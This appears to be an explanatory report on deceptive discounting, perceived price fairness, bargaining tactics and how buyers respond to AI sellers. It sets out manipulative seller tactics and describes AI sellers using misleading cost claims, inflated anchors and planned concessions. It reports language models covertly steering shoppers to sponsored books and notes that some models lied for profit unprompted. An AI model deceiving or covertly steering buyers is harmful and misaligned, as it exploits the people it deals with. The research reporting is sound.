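False discounts are common. Consumers' Checkbook, an American consumer group, checked prices at 25 national retailers every week for 24 weeks from February 2025. According to AllMind AI's *Shoppers beware*, 21 of the retailers advertised discounts more than half the time, and 12 showed false discounts almost every week. Only Apple, Costco and Dell consistently offered genuine discounts.

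Some retailers raise a price shortly before cutting it. *The behavioural economics of discounting*, published in The Conversation, describes how Australia's consumer regulator accused the online retailer Kogan of advertising discounts on more than 600 items after raising their prices by at least the same percentage. If a shop raises the price of a $400 camera to $445 and then takes off 10%, the buyer sees a saving of $44.50 but pays $400.50, slightly more than the original price.

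A discounted price may also be higher than a competitor's ordinary one. The Business Standard's *Are discounts really discounts?* found a folding laptop table on the Bangladeshi site Evaly for 1,760 taka, reduced from an "original" 2,150, while a rival site, Daraz, sold the same table for 1,390. A buyer who looked only at Evaly's two prices would have thought they were saving 390 taka when they were paying 370 more than Daraz charged.

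The popularity of these tactics doesn't prove that they are profitable, since retailers might be copying one another. Donald Ngwe, who studied outlet stores while at Harvard Business School, found that artificial discounts help increase revenue, according to The Business Standard. A shop's margins could still shrink if it had to cut its real prices to get that revenue.

The best evidence on both sales and margins comes from Amazon. INFORMS's *New Research Says in Some Cases, “Yes”* describes a study that followed several product categories there for 13 months, mostly in 2017. The researchers looked at sellers who began displaying a list price when they raised the actual price. For example, a seller might raise a camera's price from $400 to $430 and add "list price $500", so shoppers see a 14% discount just when the camera has become more expensive. A few days later, the seller lowers the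 price and removes the list price.

The practice was widespread, and it increased both the number of products sold and the profit on each one. Price and sales also rise together in the photography course example. The list price may be accurate, so rules against false figures can miss the tactic. Sellers choose when to use it, and some may do so when demand is already growing, so this evidence about sales and profit is weaker than evidence from an experiment that randomly assigned list prices.

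In 2012 the American department store J.C. Penney replaced most of its coupons and markdowns with plain low prices, and lost $163 million in the first quarter of the new scheme. Huang (2018), in *Transaction Utility and Consumer Choice*, takes this as a sign that consumers are more likely to buy when they see discounts than when they see low prices without discounts. The case is suggestive, but the company was making many other changes at the time, and its regular customers had spent years learning to wait for coupons.

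### Quality signals and skeptical buyers

A list price can also help buyers. Someone who can't judge a lens may reasonably infer that a camera listed at $900 belongs to a better class than one listed at $300. In Thaler's formula, the higher list price then raises the product's value *v* as well as the reference *r*. Weaver and Frederick accept that reference prices can signal quality, especially for unfamiliar goods. Banning list prices would therefore remove some useful information along with the false comparisons.

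A high "regular" price may also persuade buyers not to wait. A shopper who isn't sure whether they will need a camera next month has a good reason to pay $400 now if they believe the price will go back up to $480, even if they take no pleasure in a bargain.

This makes sales data hard to interpret. When a list price appears on Amazon and sales rise, shoppers may be enjoying the deal, inferring quality or hurrying to buy before the price rises. The beach study separates these explanations better, because people named the most they would pay for their favorite brand of beer and had no reason to think the hotel's bottle was superior. Still, a false list price misleads buyers in all three cases. The quality inference may be the most harmful mistake, because it can leave them with a worse camera than they expected.

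Many shoppers suspect that brands offer fake discounts. In a survey reported in YouGov's *Deceptive deals or real savings*, 32% of consumers in the United Arab Emirates said that brands regularly do this, and another 43% said that they occasionally do. The figures for India were 32% and 40%. In Hong Kong, 19% thought that brands rarely do.

Buyers who are suspicious of price claims in general can still be swayed by a particular price tag. Since the 1980s, marketing researchers have found that even exaggerated reference prices influence buyers. A buyer may think most shops cheat but not know whether this one does, or may believe only part of the claimed saving.

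Suppose buyers of the photography course only half believe the "was $80" tag, so their reference rises from $50 to $65. The shop's best price is then $41.25 and its profit about $3,403, so it still gets nearly half of the extra profit the false tag would bring if buyers fully believed it. It could also write "was $110" and bring the reference back to $80. Buyers would also only half believe a shop that really did charge $80 last month, but that shop can't inflate its tag to make up for their doubt without lying.

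## What makes a price seem fair, and how can a seller use that?

Buyers accept some price rises and resent others of the same size, depending on the reason. Most people think a shop may charge more when its own costs go up, but not when its customers are desperate. These views hold prices down, but they also give sellers a motive to offer a reason buyers will accept, whether or not it is true.

### Dual entitlement

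Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, reported telephone surveys of randomly selected adults in Toronto and Vancouver. Interviewers described something a business had done and asked people to rate it as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. The researchers grouped the first two ratings as favorable and the last two as unfavorable. Some questions had two versions that differed in one detail, and nobody heard both, so people couldn't adjust one answer to match the other.

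In the best-known survey question, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 people, 82% called this unfair. In another question, a transport mix-up makes lettuce scarce, and a grocer who paid 30 cents a head more than usual raises the price by 30 cents a head. 79% found this increase acceptable. Customers pay more during a shortage in both cases, but the hardware store makes an extra $5 on each shovel, while the grocer makes only its normal profit.

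Kahneman and his coauthors call the rule behind these answers dual entitlement. Customers are entitled to the terms of a reference transaction, usually the last price they paid or the going market price, and the business is entitled to its usual profit. The business may raise prices to protect that profit, even if customers bear the whole increase, but not just because customers need the product more.

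| What the business does | Called it unfair |
|---|---|
| Raises the price of snow shovels after a storm | 82% |
| Passes on a higher wholesale price for lettuce | 21% |
| Raises the price of peanut butter already in stock when the wholesale price goes up | 79% |
| Keeps all of a $20 fall in the cost of making a table | 47% |
| Raises a tenant's rent by an extra $40 a month on learning that the tenant has taken a job nearby | 91% |

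The peanut butter answers suggest that people think a higher cost justifies a higher price only for the goods it applies to. The table answers show that people treat savings differently from losses. Most let a business pass on its losses, but about half let it keep its savings. People judged the landlord most harshly, for exploiting one tenant's reluctance to move. A pricing algorithm does something similar if it charges a shopper more because their browsing suggests they won't look elsewhere.

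In late 2020, during the pandemic, Snir, Levy and colleagues (2024) tested the rule for *Price Gouging or Market Forces?* by asking 904 Americans and 1,043 Israelis about price rises of roughly 30%. Americans judged the rise unacceptable in 46% of their answers when the reason was factory closures and in 56% when it was higher demand. For Israelis, the figures were 68% and 82%. The difference fits dual entitlement, but the rule doesn't explain everything, since 68% of Americans objected to a higher price for toilet paper even when factories had closed.

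What seems fair also varies by culture. In *Dual Entitlement Revisited*, Chen, Bolton and colleagues (2020) found that people in collectivist cultures are less willing to let businesses raise prices when costs rise but not lower them when costs fall.

### How a price becomes normal

People accept a reference transaction because it is normal, even if it isn't just. Kahneman and his coauthors note that terms that seem unfair at first can become the standard once people get used to them. If enough dealers charge more than the list price for a popular car, buyers may eventually stop objecting.

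Herz and Taubinsky, in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, measured this kind of adaptation in three experiments with 444 people. Participants divided 100 chips, which they could exchange for money. In the first 15 rounds of the main experiment, some recipients had two people competing to make them an offer, so they got generous offers. Others competed with another recipient for a single offer and got poor offers. Everyone then moved to one-to-one bargaining and stated the lowest offer they would accept.

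The recipients who were used to generous offers set minimums that were on average 36% higher than the others'. After another 15 rounds, about half of that gap remained. The two further experiments suggested that at least half of the effect came from seeing what other people offered, and the rest from what participants had earned themselves.

A seller could therefore change what buyers consider fair by showing them high prices, even ones they never pay. Someone who has spent a month looking at $480 cameras may think $450 is reasonable. Herz and Taubinsky point out that a high price today may also make buyers more willing to pay a high price later. Their participants were dividing chips, though, and shoppers can compare a seller's prices with its competitors' prices.

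### Rejecting an unfair offer

The one-to-one bargaining in that experiment was a version of the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze devised in 1982. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second person rejects it, both get nothing. A recipient who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so the proposer could keep nearly everything. In practice, many proposers offer half, and recipients sometimes turn down smaller offers.

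Kahneman and his coauthors ran a version in which most participants would rather give up $2 than accept an unfair division of $10. In another experiment, students could split $10 equally with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly, or split $12 equally with one who had not. About three quarters chose to split the $10, which cost them a dollar each.

This constrains sellers. A price of $491 would give the buyer of the used camera only $9 of the $200 surplus, and many people would refuse such a small share if they knew. But buyers seldom know, because they can't see the lowest price the seller would accept.

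Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, tested how much it matters what traders know about each other's value and cost. They had 374 people trade an imaginary good that was worth 70 or 90 units to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30. The buyer made one offer, which the seller could accept or reject. When both knew the value and the cost, the buyers' advantage over the sellers averaged about 10% of the surplus. When the buyer knew only the value and the seller only the cost, it averaged 25%. Trades fell through about as often in both cases.

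In one experiment, buyers who valued the good at 90 made lower offers when sellers couldn't see that value, which made them look like buyers who valued it at 70. Sellers gave them the benefit of the doubt and overestimated how many low offers came from buyers with the lower value. A shop whose high margin is hidden might benefit from the same generosity. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because the buyers made the offers and nobody could say anything about their costs.

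### Cost stories

Buyers who want to know whether a markup is fair have to guess what the product cost the seller. Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat (2019), in *Pricing under Fairness Concerns*, built a model in which people enjoy a purchase less if they think the markup is high. When costs push up a price, these buyers underestimate how much costs have risen and blame part of the increase on greed. In a simple version, once buyers are used to the price, the seller charges:

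*price = cost × [1 + 1 ÷ ((1 + g × t) × e − 1)]*

Here *e* is how strongly sales respond to price, *t* is how much buyers care about fairness, and *g* ranges from 0 (buyers correctly infer costs from prices) to 1 (they infer nothing). Suppose a shop pays $300 for each camera and *e* is 3. If buyers don't care about fairness, the shop charges $450. If *t* is 2/3 and *g* is 1/2, it charges $400. Buyers' suspicion lowers the price by $50, and a seller who can persuade them that its costs are high may recover some of that $50.

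*Creating and Sharing Surplus when Consumer Entitlement Matters* (Bertini, Buehler and Halbheer, 2017) models buyers who feel entitled to a share of the surplus and resent getting less. Suppose the camera's buyer feels entitled to half, and each percentage point below that bothers them as much as losing $2. If they correctly believe that the seller's limit is $300, they will pay at most $450, because at that price they get a quarter of the surplus and their resentment cancels out their $50 gain. If the seller lies and convinces them that the camera cost $400, the surplus seems to be only $100, and they will pay up to about $467, which is $17 more.

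Perfectly rational buyers in this model ignore any claim about costs that they can't check, since a dishonest seller could make the same claim. Proof of costs, such as a certificate, helps an honest seller whose buyers underestimate its costs.

Real people seem to respond to explanations. Eyster and his coauthors describe a small 1989 telephone survey about a new 25-cent fee at cash machines, in which 58% called the fee fair when higher costs justified it and 29% when they didn't. Among people who thought the fee unfair, 52% were likely to switch banks, compared with 35% of the others. In the pandemic surveys, people disliked unexplained price rises as much as those due to demand, so a seller with no good reason for raising a price has little to gain by leaving the rise unexplained.

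A seller's explanation affects how fair a price seems, even when the price falls. In *Pricing Fairness in a Pandemic*, Friedman and Toubia told 611 people about a university that had moved its classes online, saved some money and cut tuition by 5%. When the university said the cut was to make up for the move online, people rated its fairness at 6.46 out of 9. When the university added that it was passing on its savings, the rating was 7.10, although tuition and the university's costs were the same in both versions.

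Sellers can mislead buyers with true statements about costs as well as invented ones. Suppose a camera shop's shipping costs rise by $10 per camera and its wholesale price falls by $30. The shop raises its price by $10 and truthfully cites the higher shipping costs. The buyer thinks the shop's profit is unchanged, when it has grown by $30 per camera. A language model could look for a rising cost to cite for every price increase and leave out the savings, and few shoppers could tell that anything was missing.

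These studies measured people's opinions or modeled what buyers might do. None tested false cost claims in real sales, so they don't show how much more a shopper would pay after hearing one.

### A surcharge as a lost discount

Kahneman and his coauthors also asked about a popular car with a two-month waiting list. In one version, a dealer who had been selling the car at list price began charging $200 more, which 71% of respondents called unfair. In the other, a dealer who had been selling it for $200 below list price withdrew the discount, which only 42% called unfair. The price rose by $200 in both versions, but with the list price as the reference point, the first increase is a loss and the second only ends a gain.

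A seller can make a later price increase seem fairer by presenting the current price as a discount. A shop that wants to charge $400 for a camera now and $440 later can write "$440, now $40 off" on the tag. When the offer ends, some customers will feel that they missed a bargain, whereas going from a plain $400 to $440 would have looked like a price increase. Kahneman and his coauthors predicted that businesses would often use discounts instead of lowering their posted prices, partly because customers object less when a discount ends than when a posted price rises.

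People also care about who gets the extra money. When a store auctioned a scarce doll the week before Christmas, 74% of respondents called it unfair, but only 21% did when the proceeds went to UNICEF. A seller might try to win similar approval by mentioning a donation, although a store that gives away only a small part of the extra money may win much less approval.

### Concessions and the midpoint

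People who haggle tend to see meeting in the middle as fair. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examined offers in seven real settings, including used-car sales between dealers, injury claims, rickshaw rides in Jaipur and nearly 7 million eBay negotiations. People usually moved less than halfway towards the other side, but in every setting offers clustered exactly at the midpoint of the last two. Recipients accepted these midpoint offers more often than offers that were slightly better for them. The later version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (2024), adds that midpoint offers are less likely to make the other side walk away.

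The midpoint between two offers differs from the midpoint of the surplus. If the camera's seller asks $600 and the buyer offers $340, the gap runs from $340 to $600, but only prices between $300 and $500 benefit both. Keniston and his coauthors suggest that people treat the gap as the amount to share because they can't see each other's limits. After each side has turned down the other's offer, the gap is the most optimistic estimate of the surplus they can still justify.

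A seller can exploit this with an inflated opening offer, as in the earlier haggle over the camera. In the last row of the table, the anchor has also raised the buyer's counteroffer.

| Seller's opening | Buyer's counteroffer | Midpoint | Buyer's surplus at the midpoint | Price if both keep splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $460 | $340 | $400 | $100 | $380 |
| $600 | $340 | $470 | $30 | $427 |
| $600 | $382 | $491 | $9 | $455 |

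A price of $491 looks even because each side has moved $109 from its last offer, but the seller gets $191 of the $200 surplus. A buyer who would have rejected a 95% share for the seller in an ultimatum game may accept it here as a fair compromise.

A seller can also reach the midpoint in stages. Suppose it opens at $600 and drops to $540, $500 and then $470. A buyer who starts at $340 and matches each concession goes up to $400, $440 and $470. The buyer feels obliged to return each concession, but the seller has only given back $130 of the $140 it added to its opening offer. A bargaining agent could plan all these steps before the conversation starts. The evidence for this tactic from real negotiations is only indirect. Keniston and his coauthors found that one midpoint offer makes another more likely, but they didn't study concessions that a seller had planned in advance.

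The same habit can help the buyer. The buyer can respond to the $491 offer by proposing the midpoint between it and their own $382, which is $436.50. If both sides keep splitting the difference, the price settles one third of the way from the buyer's counteroffer to the seller's opening, at about $455. The buyer then has $45 of surplus instead of $9, but would have had much more after an honest opening.

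Very unequal offers may weaken the norm of splitting the difference. Keniston and his coauthors found that sellers were less likely to propose the midpoint after the buyer made an extremely low offer. If buyers react the same way to absurdly high prices, that limits how far a seller can inflate its opening price.

### How fairness holds sellers back

Sellers know that customers care about fairness. Eyster and his coauthors reviewed surveys that asked more than 12,000 firms in 14 countries why they don't change prices more often. The most common explanation was usually an unwritten agreement with customers to keep prices stable. The team also interviewed 31 French bakers, who raised the price of bread when flour, utilities or wages became more expensive. The bakers refused to raise it when tourists arrived or a local competitor went on holiday, because they said customers would be angry and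 go elsewhere.

Large companies sometimes show similar restraint. During a gasoline shortage on the US West Coast in 1920, Standard Oil of California rationed fuel instead of raising its price, and internal documents show that its managers wanted to appear fair. Kahneman and his coauthors also found that 68% of people said they would go to a drugstore five minutes further away if the closer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily shut. A seller that depends on repeat business has good reason to take that threat seriously, because customers can easily carry it out.

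Raising prices during a shortage can hurt a seller even after the shortage ends. According to Retail Brew's *New study finds shoppers are sensitive to the moral cost* (2025), research led by Margaret Campbell of the University of California, Riverside, found that raising the price of essentials can do more harm to a company's reputation than the extra sales revenue is worth.

If shovels stay at $15 after a storm, however, the store may sell out before the people who need them most arrive, and other suppliers have less reason to send more. In *Is the Price Right?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis surveyed 7,612 people in Canada and the United States and found that they were more willing to accept price surges after considering these tradeoffs. Many still objected even when the benefits were explicit.

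Buyers can't punish a price rise they don't notice, so sellers have a reason to hide it. But hiding it is risky even when the seller's costs have gone up. In five experiments, *Shrinkflation Aversion* found that the vast majority of people thought it fair to raise a price to cover higher costs, but more objected when the company put less in the package instead.

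## Do buyers respond differently when the seller is an AI?

Buyers treat AI sellers differently from human ones, but not always in the seller's favor. In some experiments they resent a bad price less when an AI sets it, and they defer more to its numbers. In others they offer an AI less than they would offer a person. Experimenters disagree about whether people turn down an AI's unfair offers more or less often, and the answer seems to depend partly on who gets the money.

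### Less blame for a bad price

Anger at a price often depends on the motive buyers see behind it. In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023) compared reactions to the same offer from a person and from an AI, which has no obvious motives. One case involved concert tickets and another ride-hailing prices, according to WXYZ's *Chatbots better than humans for delivering bad news, study finds*.

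Garvey and colleagues found that when an offer was worse than expected, people were more likely to accept it from an AI than from a person, and were more satisfied afterwards. When the offer was better than expected, they responded more warmly to a person. The researchers give the example of a passenger who rides downtown and then finds that the trip home costs three times as much. A human dispatcher who quoted that fare would seem greedy, but people usually don't think of software as greedy, or as generous when it offers a bargain.

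Making the AI look more human strengthened buyers' impression that it had intentions. A company could therefore announce price increases through a plain bot and discounts through a humanlike one. Garvey and colleagues give managers much the same advice, but they also call buyers' leniency a "blind spot" and ask whether companies can ethically use it.

Other researchers have confirmed only half of this result. Digital Journal's *How does AI make us feel about ourselves?* describes work led by Gizem Yalcin Williams of the University of Texas at Austin, who also found that people were happier to hear good news from a human, but that bad news felt the same from either source. The evidence that an AI gets less credit for a good offer is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it gets less blame for a bad one.

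Buyers who stay calm may still not have accepted the price. *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes* (Huang, Suri and Sénécal, 2025) reports three experiments in which people who got a bad result from an AI were more likely to take the matter to a human than those who got it from a person. They thought a human would be easier to persuade. The effect was weaker when the company told them that its AI and its staff reached similar decisions. Buyers can't appeal to a human if a shop is staffed entirely by bots.

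People's opinions of an AI also poorly predict what they do. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 943 results from studies with about 282,000 respondents. Customers tended to be skeptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms, but chose them and bought from them about as readily as they did with people. The studies range from robots that serve coffee to algorithms that decide on loans, so they provide little evidence about haggling in particular.

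### Trusting the algorithm's number

An anchor may influence a buyer more if the buyer thinks the seller knows the market. *Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) reports five studies of negotiations with shops, between businesses and between private individuals. People adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm had made the offer, because they thought the algorithm was more precise and better informed.

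In the used camera haggle, the buyer countered a $600 opening price with $382. If the buyer trusted the $600 price slightly more because an algorithm set it, and countered with $400 instead, the midpoint would rise from $491 to $500, eliminating the buyer's remaining $9 of surplus.

The effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, who can least afford to overpay. Shen and Jin reduced the effect by casting doubt on the AI's accuracy. As with other anchors, buyers can reasonably trust the number only if the seller quotes an honest price.

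Garvey and colleagues did their research before ChatGPT came out, and Shen and Jin asked people to respond to scenarios. More recent experiments have paid people to bargain with a language model in real time.

### Bargaining live with a language model

In March 2026, Fu and colleagues recruited 78 students at the University of Osaka and put 26 in each of three groups. Students in the first group bargained with each other, and those in the second bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The third group also bargained with GPT-5.4, but the points the model won could determine what another participant was paid. Everyone played ten rounds and switched roles at random.

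In each round, the first player proposed how to divide 100 points. If the second player refused, they made a counteroffer, and if the first player refused that, the first player made a final offer. If the second player refused that too, both got nothing. The first player's points fell to 60% of their original value in the second stage and 36% in the third, while the second player's fell to 40% and 16%.

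These rules favor the first player. In the third stage, the first player could demand practically all 100 points, which would be worth 36. To avoid that, the second player would have to offer 60 points in the second stage, which would also be worth 36 to the first player (0.6 × 60). That would leave the second player with 40 points, worth 16 (0.4 × 40). A second player who cared only about money should therefore accept 16 points at the start, and a first player who knew this would offer no more. Hardly any first players offered so little, even to the AI.

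| | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI opponent whose points could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer made by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits, out of 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of unfair opening offers that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Average earnings of people who moved first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |

People were less generous to the AI than to one another, and they earned about five points more by moving first against it. They weren't noticeably more generous when a person might receive the AI's points. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong position may have outweighed any sympathy.

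The results were different when people received offers. Fu and colleagues called an offer unfair if it gave the recipient fewer than 50 points. Over all ten rounds, people accepted unfair offers about equally often from humans and from the AI, but in the last five rounds they were more likely to reject those from humans. People who had faced the AI also reported less anger and disappointment afterwards. This fits the idea that buyers blame machines less, although the difference in rejections took several rounds to appear.

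In the third group, where the AI's points could go to another participant, people rejected hardly any of its unfair offers. Refusing a 60–40 split could deprive another student of 60 points, whereas it punishes nobody if the other side is only software.

Some people still gave up money to reject an unfair split from a machine. In the second group, all 18 people who rejected the AI's opening offer then asked for a split that would have earned them less than the offer. Of the 15 who rejected a human's offer, 11 did the same. The samples are tiny, but they show no sign that people stop caring about fairness when they bargain with software.

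As the seller, GPT-5.4 knew the rules but had no sales strategy, and it opened with exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a mildly unfair offer, not to the kind of opening a profit-seeking agent might choose. The researchers also told participants that their own payment could depend on an AI's earnings, but left the third group to infer that the AI's points might go to someone else.

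### The cost of an AI label

A much larger experiment confirms that people offer less to an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, put 2,234 people in the United States into groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two members could make a deal and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. Every player was human, but players saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI". The label was the only systematic difference, so the results can't be due to the way an AI bargains.

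When people labelled "Human" faced one "Human" and one "AI" opponent, their first proposals gave the "Human" opponent 3.33 points on average and the "AI" opponent 2.39. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about £0.73 a round, roughly 18% less than the £0.88 the others earned. They were left out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from getting worse terms when they were included. The gap didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same opponents.

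If shoppers behave the same way, an AI seller will receive lower offers than a human one, and this would partly offset any advantage from escaping blame. A shop might then prefer buyers to think they were haggling with a person, at least until it had to announce an unwelcome price. The evidence is indirect, because the participants divided points and had no product to value.

### Why people might reject an AI more often

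Some researchers have found that people respond differently to unfair offers when they come from an AI. Fu and colleagues cite *Inequity aversion toward AI counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025), in which people played the ultimatum game repeatedly. Compared with offers from a human, people rejected an AI's offers more often when the offers put them at a disadvantage and less often when the offers favored them. Fu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Erlei and colleagues (2022), in which many recipients preferred to face a human even when this cost them money.

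In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally didn't respond differently to an algorithm than to a human. They told some participants that the algorithm imitated people, told others that it maximized its own gains, and gave the rest no explanation. All three groups responded similarly.

The conflict is easier to understand if an AI weakens two feelings at once. People may be less angry at its unfair offers, which makes them readier to accept. They may also have no qualms about leaving it with nothing, which makes them readier to refuse. Suppose someone values each point that another person gets at 0.2 of one of their own, and a 60–40 split from a person annoys them as much as losing 45 points. The value of accepting is:

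*own points + 0.2 × other person's points − annoyance*

For an offer from a person, this is 40 + 12 − 45 = 7, so they accept. If an AI makes the offer and nobody gets its points, the 12 disappears. They refuse if they are as annoyed as before (40 − 45 = −5), but accept if their annoyance falls to 30 (40 − 30 = 10). If the AI's points go to a person and the annoyance is still 30, the value rises to 22 (40 + 12 − 30), which makes acceptance most likely. The numbers are invented, but the last case fits the high acceptance rate in Fu and colleagues' third group, and the two cases where nobody gets the AI's points show how similar experiments could give opposite results.

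The form of the negotiation also matters. In *Haggling with a bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026), which Fu and colleagues also describe, people played retailers who bargained with a language model over the wholesale price and quantity of goods. In most versions, the results resembled those between two humans. But the model got higher prices when the retailers would be stuck with any unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Language models may therefore do better when the buyer carries the risk and can't discuss the terms freely.

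### Buyers who outwait the algorithm

Shoppers can change what an ordinary pricing algorithm learns about them, even though they can't haggle with it. The legal scholar Haggai Porat has studied algorithms that charge more to people who bought before and less to people who declined. Omri Ben-Shahar reviewed this research in the law journal Jotwell in 2025.

Suppose a shop sells printer cartridges for $40 in January. In February, its algorithm charges $45 to those who bought one and $25 to those who didn't. Someone who values each cartridge at $50 gains $15 by buying both times, but $25 by waiting until February. Someone who values each at $70 gains $55 by buying both times and $45 by waiting. At these prices, anyone who values a cartridge at less than $60 is better off waiting.

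Porat ran a laboratory experiment with several rounds of purchases, in which each person's price depended on what they had bought before. Participants turned down early purchases to get better prices later, and did so more often when the experimenter explained how the pricing algorithm worked.

This is a rare case in which knowing about a seller's software helped people act against it, but the benefit may not last. In Porat's theoretical model, sellers could respond by raising early prices, so some customers would pay more because others had learned to wait. Ben-Shahar also questions whether people would be as patient with Uber or Amazon as they were in the laboratory.

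Waiting for a lower price is a calculated choice that doesn't require resentment. Fu and colleagues saw a hint of the same calculated attitude in their participants. Those who faced the AI were slightly more likely to report probing for the lowest offer it would accept, while those who faced humans more often reported retaliating against unfair offers.

### Steering buyers to a product

An AI seller can also profit by steering shoppers towards the products it wants to sell, without changing prices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used a search page, while others chatted with one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

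The software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored. Someone who ignored the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
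| Chat with a model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference. But when the researchers instructed the model to push sponsored books, the share of people who chose one nearly tripled. All five models had similar effects.

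With labels, the share of people choosing sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could have arisen by chance. The study had about 400 people in each condition and was designed to detect differences of around 10 percentage points, so labels may still have a modest benefit. Even with a warning and a label, people chose sponsored books more than twice as often as they did on the search page. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments.

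Salvi and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The accuracy score is the proportion of those books that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. When the model hid its intent, only 14.6% of people noticed any bias, but those who did were right about 68% of the books they named. Accuracy was therefore low mainly because most people didn't suspect anything.

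Secrecy also made the models less persuasive, reducing the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%. To avoid suspicion, the models made fewer flattering comparisons. When they didn't have to hide their aim, they wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on the others, and often added warnings about competing books. Those warnings, along with flat descriptions of the competing books, were the tactics most closely linked to success. The models rarely made things up, so a shopper who checked every statement might have found little that was false and still chosen a sponsored book.

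After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had really convinced people. But participants never saw what an impartial assistant would have recommended, so keeping the book doesn't prove that it suited them best. People can be content with a poor result. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a trial market, people with a weaker AI agent got worse deals but often rated fairness much as others did, according to Practical Ecommerce.

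The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep it. On the search page it fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. People who had seen the labels changed their minds as often as those who hadn't. This suggests that some buyers do resent this kind of influence, but only after someone explains it to them.

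The experiment tested which product people chose, not how much they would pay. It didn't include a human salesperson, so we can't tell from it whether an AI is more persuasive than a good shop assistant. The researchers also told the models to persuade, so the results don't show what a model would do without that instruction.

### Does it matter who profits?

People are clearly less generous when they bargain with an AI, and they don't seem to become much more generous when the AI acts for a person. In an experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, the "Human" players' advantage was £0.160 a round when participants were told that "AI" players were autonomous agents, and £0.148 when they were told that the AI players might be acting for a human. The experiment couldn't quite rule out a small effect, but Fu and colleagues also found no reliable increase in offers when the AI's points could go to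 someone else.

Who profits matters more when people decide whether to punish an unfair offer. Ozkes and colleagues found that participants were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. This result and the near-total acceptance in Fu and colleagues' third group suggest that people hold back from punishing an AI if a person would lose money as a result.

Every commercial AI seller earns money for someone, but shoppers may feel less sympathy for a retailer than students feel for one another. The closest real counterpart to the third group is an agent that sells second-hand goods for a private owner, as FishBargain does. Such an agent could say, truthfully or not, that the camera's owner is short of money. Buyers might then accept a price they would have refused from a shop, but none of these experiments tested such an appeal.

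## How do language models behave when they sell and bargain?

Language models can haggle without sales training, but not always well. Some concede at once or disclose the lowest price they would accept, while others demand nearly everything. A few have lied for profit without being told to. Most of the evidence comes from models bargaining with other models, so it shows more about what AI sellers try than about what human buyers would pay.

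### Opening high on instruction

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of 161 items from a set of Craigslist listings. The seller's target price was higher than the buyer's. They ran 322 negotiations in each of three conditions. In the first, neither side got advice about anchoring. In the second, they prompted the seller to start above its target, without naming a figure. In the third, they also warned the buyer about this tactic in its prompt.

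The study measured how well the buyer did with a utility score:

*buyer's utility = (highest acceptable price − price paid) ÷ (highest acceptable price − target price)*

A buyer scores 1 if it pays its target price, 0 if it pays its limit (the most it should accept), and below 0 if it pays more. For one apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550. The researchers set the buyer's limit 70% of the way from its target to the seller's, at $2,244. They never told the agents about these limits, so a negative score means the buyer paid a poor price by the researchers' standard, not that it exceeded a budget it was given.

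When GPT-4o played both sides, telling the seller to open high lowered the buyer's average utility from −0.04 to −0.41. For the apartment, that would mean a price increase from about $2,273 to $2,537, almost the seller's full target. Giving the buyer a warning recovered little of the loss.

| Buyer | No advice about anchoring | Seller told to open high | Seller told to open high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
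| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning model) | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The seller was GPT-4o in the first two rows and Qwen2.5 in the others.

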